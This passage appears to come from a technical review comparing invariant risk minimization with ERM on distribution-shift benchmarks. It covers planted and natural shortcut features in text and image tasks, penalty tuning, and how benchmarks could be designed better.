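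On RxRx1, IRMv1 and V-REx each lost more than 20 points, but IRMX, which applies both penalties together, lost only about one. The penalty weights and the way training started are more likely causes of the large losses than the penalties themselves, since combining the penalties should not remove a loss that they cause. Low accuracy on data like the training set would suggest that the penalty was too strong.

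PAIR had the best average rank, but it clearly beat ERM on only two datasets, CivilComments and FMoW. Its leads over ERM on Camelyon17 and PovertyMap were smaller than the spread across runs, and it did worse than ERM on iWildCam and RxRx1. The best method on RxRx1 was LISA, a form of data augmentation, with 31.9%.

The Camelyon17 results are especially hard to interpret. IRMv1 is six points behind ERM here, but Zhang, Lopez-Paz and Bottou found it two points ahead in their experiments with ordinary training. In both cases the spread across runs was larger than the gap.

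### Text with planted shortcuts

IRMv1 does much better when the researcher controls the shortcut. Grunenwald and colleagues, who trained a linear layer on a frozen language model, used three tasks: telling helpful book reviews from unhelpful ones, sorting news articles into four topics, and telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions. They created shortcuts in three ways:

- **Label-generated:** they inserted words chosen to match the label.
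- **Confounding:** a hidden variable influenced both the label and the inserted word. The word misrepresented that variable in 1% of cases in one training environment and 10% in the other.
- **Selection:** they inserted nothing, but kept examples according to whether an existing feature agreed with the label. For book reviews the feature was the star rating, and for the other two tasks it was the length of the text.

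In the test environment the shortcut pointed the wrong way. The test accuracies in per cent, averaged over three runs, were:

| Shortcut | Book reviews (ERM / IRMv1) | News topics (ERM / IRMv1) | Film genres (ERM / IRMv1) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label-generated | 11.7 / 67.2 | 41.7 / 79.8 | 14.7 / 72.8 |
| Confounding | 50.1 / 63.8 | 24.4 / 69.9 | 62.2 / 69.1 |
| Selection | 54.4 / 72.1 | 75.6 / 83.6 | 20.9 / 70.1 |

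IRMv1's gains range from 6.9 to 58.1 points and average 32.5, against an average loss of 5.2 points on data like the training set. As a rough rule based on these averages, if the shortcut will either continue as in training or reverse completely, IRMv1 has the higher expected accuracy when the chance of a reversal is above about 14%. In individual settings, this threshold lies between 4% and 36%. A milder change in the shortcut would weaken the case for IRMv1.

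The environments also need to differ. Grunenwald and colleagues varied the gap in the shortcut's strength between the two training environments. With no gap, IRMv1 behaved like ERM. A small gap was often enough for IRMv1 to start relying less on the shortcut, and test accuracy tended to rise as the gap widened.

These results are somewhat biased in IRMv1's favour, because Grunenwald and colleagues chose $\lambda$ using accuracy in the shifted environment. They used a single value, 100, for all nine settings, and most results changed little for values between 50 and 125. Still, a practitioner without shifted data would not know to look in that range.

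The confounding results are also less certain than the others. Grunenwald and colleagues write that every version of IRMv1 consistently beat ERM in their search over $\lambda$, but their detailed results for confounding show ERM ahead in all twelve combinations of task and label noise. On news topics with 20% label noise, for example, ERM scored 81.4% in the search and 24.4% in the main experiment, a difference they don't explain. The search results for the other two kinds of shortcut mostly agree with the main experiment.

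### How label noise changes the comparison

The same search shows how much IRMv1's advantage depends on label noise. These are the accuracies with label-generated shortcuts and $\lambda = 100$:

| Task | No label noise (ERM / IRMv1) | 25% label noise (ERM / IRMv1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book reviews | 41.2 / 67.6 | 6.1 / 67.2 |
| News topics | 80.7 / 73.3 | 30.9 / 80.5 |
| Film genres | 51.6 / 68.5 | 7.5 / 73.8 |

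Without label noise, the text of a news article predicts its topic so well that ERM gains little from the inserted words, and the penalty does more harm than good. The other two tasks are harder for a linear layer on frozen features, so ERM relies on the shortcut even when the labels are clean. In these tasks, how much the penalty conflicts with the training loss therefore depends on the frozen language model as well as the data.

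### Gender and profession in biographies

Grunenwald and colleagues also tested an association that already exists in text. Bias in Bios is a set of about 400,000 short biographies, each labelled with a profession and a binary gender. The researchers built ten tasks from it. In each, the model had to distinguish a profession whose biographies are mostly of men from one whose biographies are mostly of women. The model never received the gender label, but names and pronouns often reveal the person's gender.

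In the training environments, 99% and 80% of people had the majority gender of their profession, while in the test environment nobody did. ERM scored an average of 43.4% over the ten pairs and IRMv1 scored 78.8%, with IRMv1 ahead on every pair.

IRMv1's gain over ERM was larger for professions with similar biographies. On the five most similar pairs, ERM averaged 28.3% and IRMv1 72.3%. On the five least similar, they averaged 58.4% and 85.3%. When two professions share much of their vocabulary, gender is a relatively easy way to separate them, so ERM relies on it more. On the hardest pair, attorney and paralegal, ERM scored 8.4% and IRMv1 47.1%, which is still slightly worse than guessing. On the pair of DJ and paralegal, the gain of 6.6 points was half its spread across three runs.

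The association occurs naturally in the biographies, but Grunenwald and colleagues constructed much of the rest of the experiment. They resampled the biographies to create the two training environments and the complete reversal of the association. They also flipped 25% of the training labels, because otherwise the profession was too easy to recognise from the text. They set the penalty weight to 1,000, ten times its value in the experiments with planted shortcuts.

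In a further test with six professions, ERM scored 89.7% on data like the training set and 70.6% when the gender association was reversed, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. Only about a quarter of its predictions followed the misleading gender cue. This was a single run, but it suggests that gender is a much weaker shortcut when the professions come from clearly different fields.

### Fine-tuning a language model

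Freezing the language model simplifies the comparison, but practitioners often fine-tune the whole network. Dranker, He and Belinkov (2021) did this with BERT, an earlier and larger relative of DistilBERT, in *IRM—when it works and when it doesn’t*. Their task was natural language inference, in which the model decides whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.

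The first experiment was a toy version that used strings of letters. An added letter matched the label 80% and 90% of the time in training and never in the test. ERM scored 0% on the test, and IRMv1 scored 100%.

Next they moved to SNLI, a large collection of real sentence pairs. They put a marker in front of the second sentence that matched the label in 70% of examples in one training environment and 90% in the other. The accuracies were:

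| Test examples where the marker matches the label | ERM | IRMv1 | BERT trained without markers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 93.5% | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| 33% | 85.2% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| 0% | 79.2% | 83.5% | 88.9% |

IRMv1 reduced the model's reliance on the marker but did not remove it. Between the first and last rows, ERM lost 14.3 points and IRMv1 lost 8.8, while the model that never saw the markers in training lost only one point. Even when the marker was always wrong, IRMv1 outperformed ERM by 4.3 points, compared with 38 to 58 points for the inserted words in Grunenwald and colleagues' main experiment.

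Dranker and colleagues explain that the sentences alone predict the label with about 90% accuracy, while the marker does so with only about 80%. Relying on the marker therefore does little to reduce ERM's training error. The news articles without label noise show the same pattern, so label noise probably accounts for much of the difference between the two studies. Fine-tuning may also contribute, since a large network can memorise its training labels.

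### Shortcuts that were already in the data

Dranker and colleagues then studied two accidental shortcuts in existing language datasets. Sentence pairs that share many words are more often labelled as following from each other, and pairs with a negation in the second sentence are often labelled "contradiction".

To form environments, they first trained a deliberately limited model that could use only the suspect feature. They sorted the examples into those where this model made a confident correct prediction, those where it made a confident wrong one, and those where it had little idea. By mixing $m$, $n$ and $k$ examples from these three groups, they could set two quantities separately:

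$$\text{strength} = \frac{m}{m+n}, \qquad \text{prevalence} = \frac{m+n}{m+n+k}$$

For instance, if the shortcut is right on 700 examples, wrong on 300 and does not apply to another 1,000, it applies to half the data and is right 70% of the time when it applies.

IRMv1 did better than ERM when the shortcut reversed, but the improvement was small and varied a lot with the random seed. It tended to do better when the shortcut was strong and common and the training set was large. When the shortcut was weaker or rarer, or the training set was smaller, IRMv1 became less stable and ERM did better.

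As a shortcut becomes rarer, the IRMv1 penalty for using it shrinks faster than the training loss it saves. Suppose a shortcut applies to a share $\alpha$ of the examples and the model is already well calibrated on the rest. The derivative in each environment is then proportional to $\alpha$, so the penalty, which squares it, is proportional to $\alpha^2$, while the training loss saved is proportional to $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ falls from 100% to 10%, the saving shrinks tenfold and the penalty a hundredfold, so the penalty weight would have to be ten times larger to keep the same balance. In the ActorCorr experiment, where only 5% of reviews had an inserted name, the best weight improved OOD accuracy by 0.6 points.

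Natural groupings may be less useful as environments than groupings built around a known bias. According to Grunenwald and colleagues, Dranker and colleagues found limited benefits when text genres served as environments, and better results when the environments differed in how common a known bias was. Grunenwald and colleagues describe a similar pattern for language models trained with an invariance objective (Peyrard and co-workers, 2022), where the objective helped more in controlled tests of bias removal than on broad mixtures of text.

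### Why planted and natural shifts give different results

No single explanation fits all these results, but ERM and IRM may nearly tie on several DomainBed datasets because the environments contain nothing for IRM to use. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that, outside Coloured MNIST, the environment changes how the images look but probably not their correct labels. For example, a drawing and a photograph of a dog are both labelled "dog". This is close to covariate shift, where Ahuja and colleagues found little difference between ERM and IRMv1. If the environments contain nothing for IRM to use, no choice of $\lambda$ would give it an advantage.

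IRM can also go wrong when class proportions differ between natural environments. Suppose a pattern in an image is four times as likely for one species as for another, at every location. Where the two species are equally common, an image with the pattern shows the first species with probability 80%. Where the first species makes up 20% of the animals, the probability is 50%. The link from species to appearance is stable, but the best prediction from the pattern changes, so IRM's constraint treats the pattern as unreliable. Grunenwald and colleagues identify this as a basic difficulty when the label produces the features, and they kept the classes balanced to avoid it. Camera-trap locations have different mixes of species, so this may partly explain IRMv1's trouble on iWildCam.

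In other cases, the test environment may be too similar to the training data for a shortcut to do harm. Dranker and colleagues' results can be used to estimate how far a shortcut has to weaken before IRMv1 becomes more accurate than ERM. Each of their test sets mixes examples where the marker is right with examples where it is wrong, so accuracy changes linearly with the share of examples where the marker matches the label. The lines for ERM and IRMv1 cross at a share of about 63%. If the share fell from 80% in training to 70% in the test, ERM would still be more accurate, even though it relies more on the marker. A benchmark with such a mild shift would favour ERM, and ERM would be the better choice if future data looked like the test set. However, the benchmark would provide little evidence of how either method performs when the shortcut fails.

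None of these three explanations accounts for a drop from 29.9% to 8.2%. Uninformative environments should produce ties, and mild shifts should produce small losses. Changing class proportions could do more damage, but the recovery under IRMX on RxRx1 and the instability on DomainNet both point to tuning. A search that included $\lambda = 0$ would have let IRMv1 reduce to ERM on both datasets, which would have prevented the collapse but not made IRMv1 better than ERM.

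### Whether the benchmarks test the right thing

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question the datasets, asking why anyone should expect a network trained on photographs to recognise cartoons, and whether the digits in Rotated MNIST have any features that identify them at every angle. If the training data don't contain the information needed for the test, all methods will look equally good or bad. ERM already scores 98.0% on Rotated MNIST, which leaves almost no room for improvement.

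Researchers have suggested more realistic tasks, such as medical images from different hospitals or driving in different cities. Camelyon17 is one such task, but its results vary too much between runs to reliably rank methods that differ by a few points.

Benchmarks with planted shortcuts have the opposite weakness. They show whether a method can drop an unstable feature when its instability is visible across environments. But completely reversing the shortcut's association with the label is the most favourable test for IRM, because any reliance on the shortcut then increases error. Few real associations are likely to reverse so completely.

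Benchmark results would be easier to interpret if they included the accuracy of the same network trained on data from the test environment. The gap between that and ERM's OOD accuracy shows how much there is to gain. Benchmarks could also report how the suspected shortcut's relation to the label changes between the training environments, and between training and test. If that relation changes between the training environments but still holds in the test environment, ERM may be the better method there.
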